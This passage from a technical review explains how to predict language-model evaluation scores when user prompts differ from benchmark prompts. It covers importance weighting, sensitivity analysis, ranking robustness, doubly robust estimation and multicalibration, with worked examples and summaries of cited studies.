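Some mistakes in the weights make weighting improve the predictions for some generators and worsen them for others. Suppose the evaluator misclassifies some requests for advice as requests for explanations and estimates the target shares as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The errors for A, B and C are +0.08, +0.02 and −0.02, much smaller than the unweighted errors of +0.18, +0.06 and −0.06. A fourth generator, D, scores 0.9 on explanations and 0.6 on the other two kinds. Its source mean and target mean are both 0.69, so the unweighted prediction is correct, but the weighted prediction is 0.75.

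These consequences follow from algebra, and the generators are hypothetical. Nobody appears to have measured the covariance for a varied set of real language models, partly because the true weights are rarely known.

### How strong an omitted feature would have to be

Survey statisticians use a similar formula to ask how bad an unknown error in the weights would have to be to change a conclusion. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, derived it for applying the results of a randomised experiment to a different population. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, adapted it to opinion polls whose weights leave out a relevant variable, such as interest in politics. Let ρ be the correlation between the weight error and the outcome y, and let R² be the variance of the weight error divided by the variance of the ideal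 weights. Then

error = ρ · √(Var(y) · Var(ŵ) · R² / (1 − R²)).

A researcher can compute the two variances from the sample. The other two quantities are unknown, but ρ must lie between −1 and 1 and R² between 0 and 1, so the researcher can work through all the possible values. The robustness value summarizes these possibilities as a single number, the value that R² and ρ² would both need to have for the error to overturn the conclusion.

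Hartman and Huang applied this to two state polls from October 2020. In Michigan, Joe Biden led by 4.6 points in the weighted sample of 770 voters, with a robustness value of 0.11. In North Carolina, he trailed by 0.4 points in the weighted sample, with a robustness value of 0.01, so a very slight omission could have changed the predicted winner.

An evaluator can do the same for one generator's lead over another by using the difference between their grades as y. With features that detect only requests for advice, C's predicted lead over B is 0.04. If B and C succeed independently of each other within each kind of prompt, the robustness value is about 0.07.

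The formula requires the estimated weight to equal the average ideal weight among items with the same features. The weights that merge factual questions with explanations meet this condition, but weights based on misjudged shares do not. For the weights of 0.6, 1 and 2, the formula would understate the errors by a factor of 1.4 even with the correct ρ and R².

Whether a robustness value of 0.07 is reassuring depends on how strong an omitted feature could plausibly be. To gauge this, Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out a known variable, refitting the weights and measuring the difference. An evaluator could leave out prompt length, language and topic in turn, and record how much each generator's prediction changes. If leaving out language reverses the order of two generators, an unmeasured feature of similar importance could also reverse it.

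When a property is known for the source prompts but not for the target prompts, the evaluator can assume a range of target shares and refit the weights for each. In the Michigan poll, Hartman and Huang varied the share of voters who followed the election very closely from 0 to 100%, and Biden's lead hardly changed. The comparison between generators B and C would depend more on the assumed share in the earlier case where C, unlike B, is much better at easy requests for advice than at hard ones. If a share s of the target's requests for advice is easy, C's target mean is 0.53 + 0.25s, so C leads B only when s is above 0.56.

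### Differences and rankings

People who compare models usually care more about the difference between two predictions than about either one. The error in a difference is

Cov_source(ŵ − w, f_m − f_m′),

where m and m′ are the two generators. If they have similar strengths and weaknesses, f_m − f_m′ is almost constant and the errors nearly cancel. Suppose a new version of B scores 0.05 higher than the old one on every kind of prompt. With the misjudged shares, both predictions are 0.02 too high, but the predicted difference is exactly 0.05.

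The errors can add up when the models being compared are dissimilar. A's prediction is 0.06 too high and C's is 0.02 too low, so C's predicted lead over A is 0.11 instead of 0.19. The weights can therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of one model but not between models from different developers.

If one generator is at least as good as another on every kind of prompt, errors in the weights can't reverse their order, provided that the weights aren't negative. In other cases, the order can't be reversed if the predicted lead is larger than the greatest possible error in it. C's advantage over B ranges from −0.2 on factual questions to +0.2 on advice, a gap of 0.4. If the evaluator's target shares may assign a tenth of the prompts to the wrong kind, the predicted lead may be off by up to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If C's predicted lead over B is 0.02, its true lead could then be anywhere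 from −0.02 to +0.06, so B may actually be better. C's predicted lead over A is 0.11. The gap for that pair is 0.8, so the error is at most 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is too small to reverse the order.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that similar models are less sensitive. Zheng and Yang used thousands of open models' answers to five benchmarks to estimate how much success on each question depended on a model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions that depended least on family, weighted to preserve the mix of topics and difficulty. For comparison, they also rescored the models on random halves with the same mix.

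The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11–25% for a typical random half of the questions. The excess over random halves on these four benchmarks was about 10 percentage points for close pairs within a family and 17–29 points for those from different families. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected questions caused no more swaps than random ones.

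The covariance formula would predict this result, but the test made it likely. Zheng and Yang chose the questions by how much model families differed on them, so the change in weights was bound to correlate with differences between families. An error in the estimated mix of topics might not correlate with those differences. The result does show that matching topics and difficulty is not enough to determine the order of nearly tied models.

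### How much rankings depend on the weights

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how prompt weights affect model rankings. Siska and colleagues tested between 8 and 14 models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on each of four benchmarks. They drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts and recomputed the scores with each set. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and by up to 3% on the fourth, which tests news summaries. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings, while on the news summaries models almost never swapped.

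These results are little evidence of how a change in the mix of prompts would affect the scores. Siska and colleagues drew sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely, regardless of what the prompts were about. This is the same calculation as the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard way to measure sampling error. With ANLI's 1,200 prompts, sampling error alone would move the score of a model with 50% accuracy by up to about 6 points in either direction over 100,000 draws. The swaps therefore mainly show that the top two models were too close to tell apart with 1,200 prompts. A larger source set would average out random weight errors like these, but not an error in a whole topic's share of the weight.

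In another test, Siska and colleagues used weights with more structure. They grouped prompts on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, then either kept one representative of each group or weighted prompts by their distance from it. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Some of this movement may also be noise, particularly when only the representatives remained. The groups came from the models' own results, not from a sample of target prompts, so the test does not show how much a realistic target would change the ranking.

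Differences between subjects are better evidence that the mix of prompts matters. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompts. They could rank the models almost perfectly when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but many of the models' possible ranks overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects. Rankings varied more between subjects than between wordings. The models fell into several distinct groups on clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were statistically equivalent on virology. The models' scores would therefore be closer together on a target with more virology questions.

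*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, differ substantially between categories of prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that rankings from human preferences also depend on prompt length. An evaluator who misjudges the target's mix of categories or lengths could therefore misrank some models, although neither study estimated importance weights.

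### Uncertainty shared by all the generators

Since all the predictions use the same weights, their errors are correlated. Suppose the evaluator knows the source shares and each generator m's average score f_m on each of the three kinds of prompt, but estimates the target shares from N target prompts. The prediction for generator m is then the average of f_m over those N prompts, with variance Var_target(f_m)/N. With N = 100, the standard error is 0.025 for A and 0.008 for B and C. A's standard error is larger than the roughly 0.02 that comes from grading 1,000 source prompts.

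Separate intervals for the three generators would be correct, but an evaluator could easily misuse them to compare two generators. The variance of a difference is Var_target(f_m − f_m′)/N. The table compares its square root with the standard error the evaluator would get by combining the separate standard errors as if they were independent.

| Comparison | True lead | Correct standard error | If the errors were independent |
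|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| B over A | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| C over A | 0.19 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

A sample with too few requests for advice raises the predictions for both A and B, so their separate intervals overstate the uncertainty about which is better. The same sample lowers the prediction for C, so the separate intervals understate the uncertainty when comparing C with A or B.

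Guides to evaluation such as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommend comparing two models question by question, because models tend to score poorly on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated. But a paired comparison that holds the weights fixed accounts only for noise in the grades. Errors in the weights may shift the two models' predictions in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the interval for the difference can be narrower or wider than it would be if the errors in the two predictions were independent.

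A joint bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two generators' predicted scores, including the uncertainty from fitting the weights. In each round, the evaluator samples the source and target prompts with replacement, keeping all the generators' grades for each source prompt together, then refits the weights and recomputes every prediction. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the difference between two predictions gives an interval for that difference, and the share of rounds in which a generator ranks first shows how secure its lead is. With cross-fitting, all copies of a prompt must go into the same fold.

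Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a similar bootstrap for ordinary leaderboards, which have no weights to refit. They applied it to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The two models tied for first place at 79.2% came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the bootstrap samples, and the next model came first in 26.4%. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

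They also estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The model with the highest observed score is likely to owe part of that score to luck, which is called the winner's curse. This effect should also apply to weighted predictions, probably more strongly, because uneven weights make them noisier. An evaluator who picks the generator with the best prediction should expect its true target mean to be somewhat lower than predicted.

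Xu and colleagues draw only 268 of the 500 tasks each time and then rescale the result, because the ordinary bootstrap can fail when models are tied. Nobody seems to have tested this correction with estimated weights. Refitting the weights also reveals only the random part of their error. If the features leave out how difficult a request is, no refitted set of weights will account for it, and the intervals may be narrow but centered on the wrong values.

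### Why success on old generators may not carry over

An evaluator can check the weights by grading some target answers from a few older generators. If the predictions for these generators are accurate, the weight errors have little covariance with their scores. The same weights could still give an inaccurate prediction for a new generator, because its scores may covary with the errors.

The weights 0.625, 0.625 and 2.5 merge factual questions with explanations, which causes an error of 0.11 times the difference between a generator's scores on those two kinds. If all the old generators score 0.7 on both, their predictions are exactly right, and testing twenty more generators like them would not reveal the problem. But if a new generator can search the web and scores 0.95 on factual questions and 0.6 on explanations, its prediction is 0.04 too high.

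The source grades can help show whether a check on the old generators is relevant to a new one. If the new generator's score function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the old ones, its error is the same weighted sum of the old errors. In the example, f_C equals 1.4 − f_B, so if an evaluator had found an error of +0.02 for B, they could work out that C's error was −0.02. For real generators, the evaluator could regress the new generator's grades on those of the old ones. The old generators cannot test any part of the new score function that the regression doesn't explain. A few dissimilar generators are therefore more useful for the check than many similar ones. The four generators in the trial by Shi and colleagues, for instance, were all CodeLlama models of different sizes, which probably share many strengths and weaknesses.

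No study seems to have tested this reasoning with importance weights, but research on related prediction problems has found similar failures. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods that use complete results for some models to predict other models' benchmark scores from only 50 questions. When the researchers split the models at random, the best methods were about 40% more accurate than the plain average over 50 random questions. When they used weaker models' results to predict the strongest models' scores, most methods did no better than the plain average. The methods worked best for models whose answers resembled those of the models already seen. One method, which adds a correction from the new model's own grades, beat the plain average in both settings, though usually by a modest amount.

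Two studies suggest that the age of the older models affects prediction accuracy. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used 84 models and found that a model's scores were easier to predict when the training data included a closely correlated model and others released at about the same time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted models' abilities by having AI judges compare their answers on old benchmarks. The errors varied substantially between release periods, even though each prediction used models from the period just before.

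*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues, 2026) addresses weights more directly. Its method, BenchAlign, adjusts the weight of each benchmark question until the weighted scores put one group of models in a desired order. It then uses those weights to rank another group. The desired order came from reward models, which are trained to imitate judgements of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The data covered 4,576 models. The table shows the share of pairs of unseen models that BenchAlign ranked correctly.

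| Desired ranking | Random tenth of models held out | Models above 70 billion parameters held out |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| Honesty, first reward model | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| Honesty, second reward model | 86.2% | 74.6% |

For models above 30 billion parameters and the first helpfulness ranking, BenchAlign's learned weights ordered 76.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for equal weights. But the learned weights were 8 to 19 points less accurate for large models than for a random tenth of the models. Errors in the weights may not explain all of this loss, since the large models could be closer to one another in quality and therefore harder to rank. The methods that Gutierrez and colleagues used for comparison also did worse on large models, although they don't learn from the desired ranking.

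BenchAlign derives its weights from the desired ranking of models instead of the text of target prompts, so they are not importance weights. They can also be negative, which means a model that answers more questions correctly can get a lower score. When models were added to the training group from smallest to largest, weights learned from fewer than 500 models ranked those above 30 billion parameters no better than chance. Results improved once the group included models with one to three billion parameters, and adding models beyond about the first thousand made little difference.

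## Combining the weights with a model that predicts scores

An evaluator can also use the source grades to learn how the generator's score depends on the prompt. Outcome regression, also called imputation, fits a model g(x) that predicts the score from a prompt's features, then averages its predictions over the N target prompts z_j:

regression estimate = (1/N) Σ g(z_j).

If the only feature is the kind of prompt, g(x) is the average source grade for that kind, and the result is the same as post-stratification. With richer features, the two methods differ. Regression doesn't need a density ratio, so no single grade can dominate the prediction because of a very large weight.

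A model that predicts scores may extrapolate badly to prompts unlike those in the source set. Suppose a generator scores 0.9 on prompts of 100 words and 0.8 on prompts of 300 words, the longest in the source set. A straight line through these points predicts 0.45 for a prompt of 1,000 words, while a decision tree, which splits prompts into groups and predicts each group's average, gives about 0.8. The source grades support neither figure. With weighting, a low effective sample size often reveals that the target is far from the source, but a regression's predictions are equally smooth whether the target is near or far.

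A regression can also go wrong on prompts the source does contain. To avoid overfitting, most fitting methods pull predictions towards the overall average, most strongly for rare prompts. If a model predicts 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for generator A in the three-kind example instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, its average over the source distribution is 0.71, which is almost exactly right, but its average over the target is 0.62, which is 0.08 too high.

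### Building the doubly robust estimate

The source grades can help correct such a predictor, because they show how far off it is on each kind of prompt. For generator A, the residual y − g(x), which is the grade minus the prediction, averages +0.1 on factual questions, 0 on explanations and −0.2 on advice.

Adding the plain average of the source residuals to the regression estimate is not enough. That average is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01, which moves the prediction from 0.62 to 0.63, further from the truth. The predictor's worst errors are on advice, which is more common in the target, so the residuals need importance weights:

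doubly robust estimate = (1/N) Σ g(z_j) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) (y_i − g(x_i)).

With the true weights of 0.4, 1 and 2.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.2 = −0.08, and the prediction is 0.54, which is correct.

The estimate is also correct if the weights are wrong but the predictor is exact, because the residuals then average zero on every kind of prompt. The table gives the predictions for generator A with three sets of weights. The wrong weights, 0.6, 1 and 2, come from the earlier example in which the evaluator misjudged the target shares.

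| Weights | No predictor | Imperfect predictor | Exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| All equal to 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The evaluator must not train the predictor on the same prompts used to compute its residuals. If the predictor has memorised the source grades, its residuals are zero, so the correction disappears no matter how bad its predictions are on new prompts. Cross-fitting, which the evaluator may already use for the weights, also solves this problem.

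### The product of the two errors

In a large sample the doubly robust estimate approaches E_target[g] + E_source[ŵ (f − g)]. Subtracting the true mean, E_target[f], leaves

error = E_source[ŵ (f − g)] − E_target[f − g].

By the identity behind importance weighting, the last term equals E_source[w (f − g)], so

error = E_source[(ŵ − w)(f − g)].

This is the covariance formula for weighting alone, with the residual f − g replacing the score f. With the wrong weights and the imperfect predictor, the error for generator A is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.03. The regression alone is off by 0.08 and the weights alone by 0.06.

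The error cannot exceed the product of the two models' root-mean-square errors, here 0.265 × 0.114 = 0.030. Because the errors multiply, neither model has to be very accurate. Even if both errors shrink only as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for the error of an average. With n = 10,000 prompts, two errors of 0.1 would add at most 0.01 to the prediction's error.

However, the combination can be less accurate than weighting alone if the predictor is bad. Suppose a generator scores 0.7 on every kind of prompt, but the predictor predicts 0.5 for advice prompts. The self-normalised weighted estimate is exactly right with any weights, while the doubly robust estimate with the wrong weights is 0.02 too low.

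Double robustness also doesn't protect against a missing feature or a failure of the covariate shift assumption, because the weights and the predictor depend on the same assumptions. In the earlier case where generator C is better at easy requests for advice and the target has more hard ones, weights based on the three kinds of request predict 0.73 instead of the correct 0.63. A predictor based on those kinds also gives 0.73, and its residuals average zero within each kind, so the doubly robust estimate is still 0.73.

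When the source has no prompts like some of those in the target, exact weights correct the predictor only on the rest of the target. For example, if 10% of the target prompts are in Polish and the source has none, the generator averages 0.60 on the other prompts, and the predictor gives 0.5 for the Polish ones, then the estimate is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the 0.05 from the Polish prompts is extrapolation.

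The gain in precision may be small too. With 100 source prompts, exact weights and an exact predictor, the combined estimate for generator A has a standard error of 0.058, compared with 0.065 for the self-normalised estimate. For generator C, the standard errors are 0.053 and 0.054. A predictor removes the variation between kinds of prompt, but most of the noise comes from whether the generator happens to pass or fail on each prompt.

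### Tests with AI judges

If the evaluator runs the generator on the target set, an AI judge can cheaply rate the answers, and the predictor can use those ratings as a feature alongside the prompt. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* with judges told to rate as a person of a given age, race or education would. They wanted to estimate the average human rating when both the conversations and the raters differ between source and target. Some raters failed to give a rating, so the weights also had to correct for dropout.

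Guerdan and colleagues built one fully artificial dataset and two from real conversations. The first real set used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats with language models. The source chats were about controversial topics, and the target chats had no set topic. GPT-5 stood in for the human raters, using a scale of 1 to 100. The second real set used 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset, with 25 human ratings each on a scale of 1 to 4. Its source conversations contained one type of harm and its target conversations several. They reduced each text embedding to 15 numbers before estimating the weights. They varied the size of the shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the simulated raters, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table shows the average error and how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

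| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted source mean | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Regression alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no weighting on both real datasets. This may be partly because Guerdan and colleagues used the plain estimate, which is sensitive to the average weight. If the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, a mean rating of 80 becomes 56. In the doubly robust estimate, the same error scales only the average residual, which is much smaller. A comparison with the self-normalised estimate would have shown how much of the failure came from the scale of the weights.

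How the weights were fitted also made a large difference. The better version minimises what Guerdan and colleagues call a Riesz loss, which is the uLSIF objective with an adjustment for dropout. The other version fits the density ratio and the probability of a completed rating separately, then divides one by the other, so their errors compound.

These tests favour the method in some ways. In the main experiments, the judges' ratings were simulated by adding controlled noise to the true ratings, and coverage on the two real datasets reached the nominal level only when the simulated ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the true ones. Real judges on DICES did less well, with a correlation of 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, although several gave coverage similar to that of simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6. The shifts were also simulated, by mixing two pools of conversations,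 which ensures some overlap unless the mixture is extreme.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) examined weak overlap in *OTROPE*. They keep the distribution of prompts fixed and predict a new model's score from an old model's graded answers, so they weight responses rather than prompts. The form of the estimate is otherwise the same. In their toy case, 1,000 graded examples come from one distribution and 2,000 ungraded examples come from another, and the proxy predictor ignores the variable that shifts.

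At the middle level of shift, the two distributions are four standard deviations apart in one direction. The true target mean is 6 and the predictor averages 0, so the weighted correction has to be 6. But a typical graded example has a weight of about exp(−8), or 0.0003, and the sample will rarely contain an example from beyond the target's mean. The weighted residuals therefore sum to far too little, and the estimate falls back towards the faulty prediction of 0. Using unweighted residuals would give an estimate of about 2. Dividing by the sum of the weights would keep the correction from shrinking too far, but the correction would then depend on a handful of examples.

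OTROPE replaces density ratios with weights from optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total distance. It assigns each ungraded answer's share of the weight to graded answers with similar embeddings, so the weights always sum to one. The method assumes that residuals change smoothly between similar answers, which can fail when two nearly identical answers differ in one crucial fact.

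On real data, Xiang and colleagues predicted how often people would prefer a model's answers to its opponents'. When they used small language models as judges and combined the judges with a learned weighting, the average errors on human votes from Chatbot Arena were as follows.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Judges plus unweighted residuals | 0.086 | 0.075 |
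| Judges plus residuals weighted by a classifier | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Classifier weights hardly improved on unweighted residuals here. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the neural embeddings with TF-IDF features, the classifier-weighted errors fell to 0.023 and 0.006, against 0.013 and 0.006 for OTROPE. Much of the apparent difference between the weighting methods thus came from the choice of features. The ranking of the methods is tentative because the experiment on this dataset used only two target models and ten repetitions.

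### A few grades from the target

If the evaluator can grade answers to a random sample of target prompts, the residuals no longer need weights. The sample already has the right mix of prompts, so every weight is exactly 1 and the product of errors is zero however bad the predictor is. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). A better predictor only reduces the variance.

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, use the same few target labels to improve the predictor as well. They split the labels into folds, use all but one fold to learn a simple correction to a predictor from the source domain, and compute residuals on the remaining fold. Two coefficients, also estimated from the labels, set how much the estimate relies on the original predictor and on the correction. If both are zero, the estimate is the plain average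 of the target labels. Vadlamani and colleagues prove that, with the best coefficients, the estimate's variance in large samples is no higher than that of the plain average or of PPI with the original predictor.

One of their examples shows how misleading a regression can be without target labels. A model trained on bicycle rentals in 2011 predicted an average of 150 rentals an hour for 2012, but the true average was 235. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual numbers, so they tracked which hours were busier even though they were too low on average. With 100 labelled hours from 2012, the full method had 14% of the mean squared error of a plain average of those labels, which is about the accuracy a plain average would reach with 720 labels.

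The gains for language models were much smaller. With 500 human votes, the method reduced the mean squared error of estimated model strengths by 3.5% on Chatbot Arena and 6.7% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people had also compared. The plain estimate would need about 518 and 536 votes to be as accurate. A version without the separate coefficient for the original predictor was 6% worse than the plain estimate on Chatbot Arena. With too few votes on Chatbot Arena, fitting the strengths of 20 models became unstable for every method except the plain one. The proof that the method is no less accurate than the plain estimate covers only large samples.

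Given these results, an evaluator with 500 target grades would gain little from adding judges like these. Without any target grades, the evaluator has to trust that either the weights or the predictor is accurate.

### Predicting a new generator from old ones

The predictions can also come from other language models' results on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues built a doubly robust estimate this way in their comparison of 11 methods for predicting benchmark scores. They ran each new model on 50 random questions and fitted a regression that predicts its result on a question from the older models' results. They then averaged the regression's predictions over the other questions and corrected the average with the residuals from the 50. The correction needed no density ratio because the sample was random and the prompts did not shift.

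The table shows the average error, in percentage points, across 19 benchmarks. In the second column, the new models were the top 30% and the older ones were the bottom half.

| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the 50 results, no correction | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 3.3 | 4.0 |
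| Plain average of 100 questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The uncorrected regression predicts a model's overall score directly from its 50 results. For stronger models, its error was almost three times that of the plain average. The doubly robust estimate beat the plain average for these models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although its advantage shrank to about 2% with 200 questions. For similar models, the correction helped about as much as grading another 50 questions, but it helped less for stronger models.

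The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results. On a large benchmark, the correction removes up to ρ² of the variance. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the typical error by 29%, and one of 0.5 by only 13%. Zhang and colleagues observed similar average reductions of 30% and 13%. Old results help least with a new generator whose strengths are unfamiliar, because its ρ is low.

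*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern in a later test, which used results from 30 weaker models to predict the scores of the top 30% of models on seven datasets. A plain random sample did better than every method except the doubly robust one, and the confidence intervals for these two overlapped on all four measures of accuracy.

Some predictors use the text of the prompt, so they can also predict scores on prompts that no model has answered. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, by Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), trains a language model on human votes to output a strength for every model on a given prompt. An evaluator could turn these strengths into win rates and average them over a target set. This is outcome regression for many generators at once, and it carries the same risk when the target prompts differ from those that people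 voted on.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also estimates its own uncertainty. The method models the score function as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar prompts have similar scores. It uses older models' results to determine which prompts are similar, either directly, when those models answered the same questions, or through text embeddings. It then selects the target prompts for which grading would most reduce the uncertainty in the average score. The paper reports that the method's estimates came within one percentage point of the true score with 8 to 65 times fewer graded prompts than competing methods, often with between 1 and 27 graded prompts.

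This efficiency depends on the new generator resembling the old ones. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the new score function comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful for a much stronger generator. As a safeguard, ProEval groups generators by their results on other benchmarks and gives no estimate if the new generator's group has fewer than three members. This is sensible, but it leaves the evaluator without an estimate for a novel generator. A weighted correction with source grades would not need this assumption, though it would need overlap between the prompts.

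### Correcting the predictor in advance

The doubly robust estimate needs new weights for every target. Multicalibration avoids this by correcting the predictor for many possible targets beforehand. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, call a predictor g multicalibrated if

|E_source[c(x) (y − g(x))]| ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection and some small α. A function c might equal 1 for prompts in Polish and 0 for all others, in which case the condition limits the predictor's total error on Polish prompts. (Stricter definitions also require accuracy at each level of the prediction.)

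The connection with weighting appears when c is the density ratio w of some target. The condition then says that the weighted correction in the doubly robust estimate is already close to zero, so the evaluator can leave it out and simply average g over the target prompts. If the collection contains only an approximation c to w, the scores lie between 0 and 1 and covariate shift holds,

|error| ≤ α + E_source|w − c|.

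In the three-kind example, a predictor that is right on average for each kind gives the correct mean for any mix of the three. Suppose instead that a predictor for generator A is right on average only for advice and for the other two kinds combined. It predicts 0.825 for those two kinds and a target mean of 0.56, when the correct mean is 0.54. Weights that distinguish only advice from the rest also give 0.56.

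To build such a predictor, an algorithm starts from an ordinary one and searches the collection for a function correlated with the predictor's residuals. It adjusts the predictions to remove that correlation, and repeats until it finds no more correlated functions. The algorithm uses only source data.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on death rates. The source was a health survey of 20,050 Americans, 27.7% of whom died within 15 years, and the target was another survey with a rate of 17.6%. The unweighted source mean was off by 10.1 points. Importance weights reduced the error to 2.4 points, a random forest to 1.1, and a multicalibrated random forest to 0.5. A forest trained on weighted data did slightly better, at 0.35. Across 12 groups by sex, age and ethnicity, the multicalibrated forest had a smaller error than the plain forest in 11 and a smaller error than the overall importance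 weights in nine. Its estimate was still 1.8 points too high for people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% died.

Someone who corrects a predictor in advance has to anticipate how future targets might differ, because the collection of functions has to suit the shift. In a second test, Kim and colleagues predicted voter turnout from an online survey and exaggerated the differences between source and target step by step. The plain random forest's error grew with the shift, while multicalibration with linear functions kept the error low. Multicalibration with decision trees left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic curve.

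Researchers working with language models have applied multicalibration mainly to models used for measurement, such as classifiers and judges. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, use an imperfect classifier to estimate how common a category is in a population. They show that corrections based on a classifier's overall error rates fail under covariate shift, because those rates depend on the mix of cases. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias when a language model classified political texts from four countries. An evaluator could use the same approach with an AI judge's verdicts to estimate what share of answers are bad. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects judges that choose between two answers, and reports less bias and better performance on five datasets.

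Prompts can be grouped using their text. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, form groups by clustering embeddings or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They choose groups that are related to whether the answer is correct, as an evaluator would also want to do.

Doing without weights requires more from the source data, which Linder and colleagues stress should cover the main features on which future targets may differ. If a source set of 1,000 prompts contains five legal questions, their average residual has a standard error of up to 0.22, which is too uncertain for any algorithm to calibrate the predictor for legal questions with much confidence. For a target with 10% legal questions, this alone can add as much as 0.022 to the standard error of the prediction. An evaluator who already knew the target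 could grade more legal questions, but correcting the predictor in advance means including enough questions of every kind that might matter.

Multicalibration also requires a predictor for each generator, whereas importance weighting requires a set of weights for each group of customers. The earlier company, with twenty generators and five groups, would fit twenty predictors instead of five sets of weights. Multicalibration would then need no further fitting for a sixth group. It would need a new predictor for a twenty-first generator, while importance weighting could reuse all the existing weights.

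## Experiments with controlled shifts

In an experiment with a controlled shift, researchers create the source and target sets themselves, often by drawing two samples with different mixes from one graded collection. Each example keeps its grade, so covariate shift holds by construction. The researchers can also ensure that the sets overlap, and they know the true weights and target mean. If weighting then fails, the cause is the method or the sample size. A trial between two existing benchmarks, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, cannot isolate the cause of a failure in this way. However, success in a controlled experiment doesn't show how often covariate shift and overlap hold for real users' prompts.

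### Correcting AI judges on new tasks

Afrin and Shihab compared controlled shifts with natural changes of task. They studied AI judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and tested whether a formula for correcting those probabilities on one task still works on another. They did not predict an average score, but the identity behind the weights is the same, with the judge's squared error in place of the generator's score.

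The eight tasks had 40 items each and ranged from arithmetic word problems and yes-or-no questions to summaries and programming. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered all 320 items. Twelve open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the answers. For each judge and each ordered pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 items from the source task and tested it on 24 items from the target task. They kept the other 16 target items as a small labelled sample. The 13 judges and 56 ordered pairs make 728 transfers. Eight of the judges also rated answers from a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, which brings the total to 1,176 transfers.

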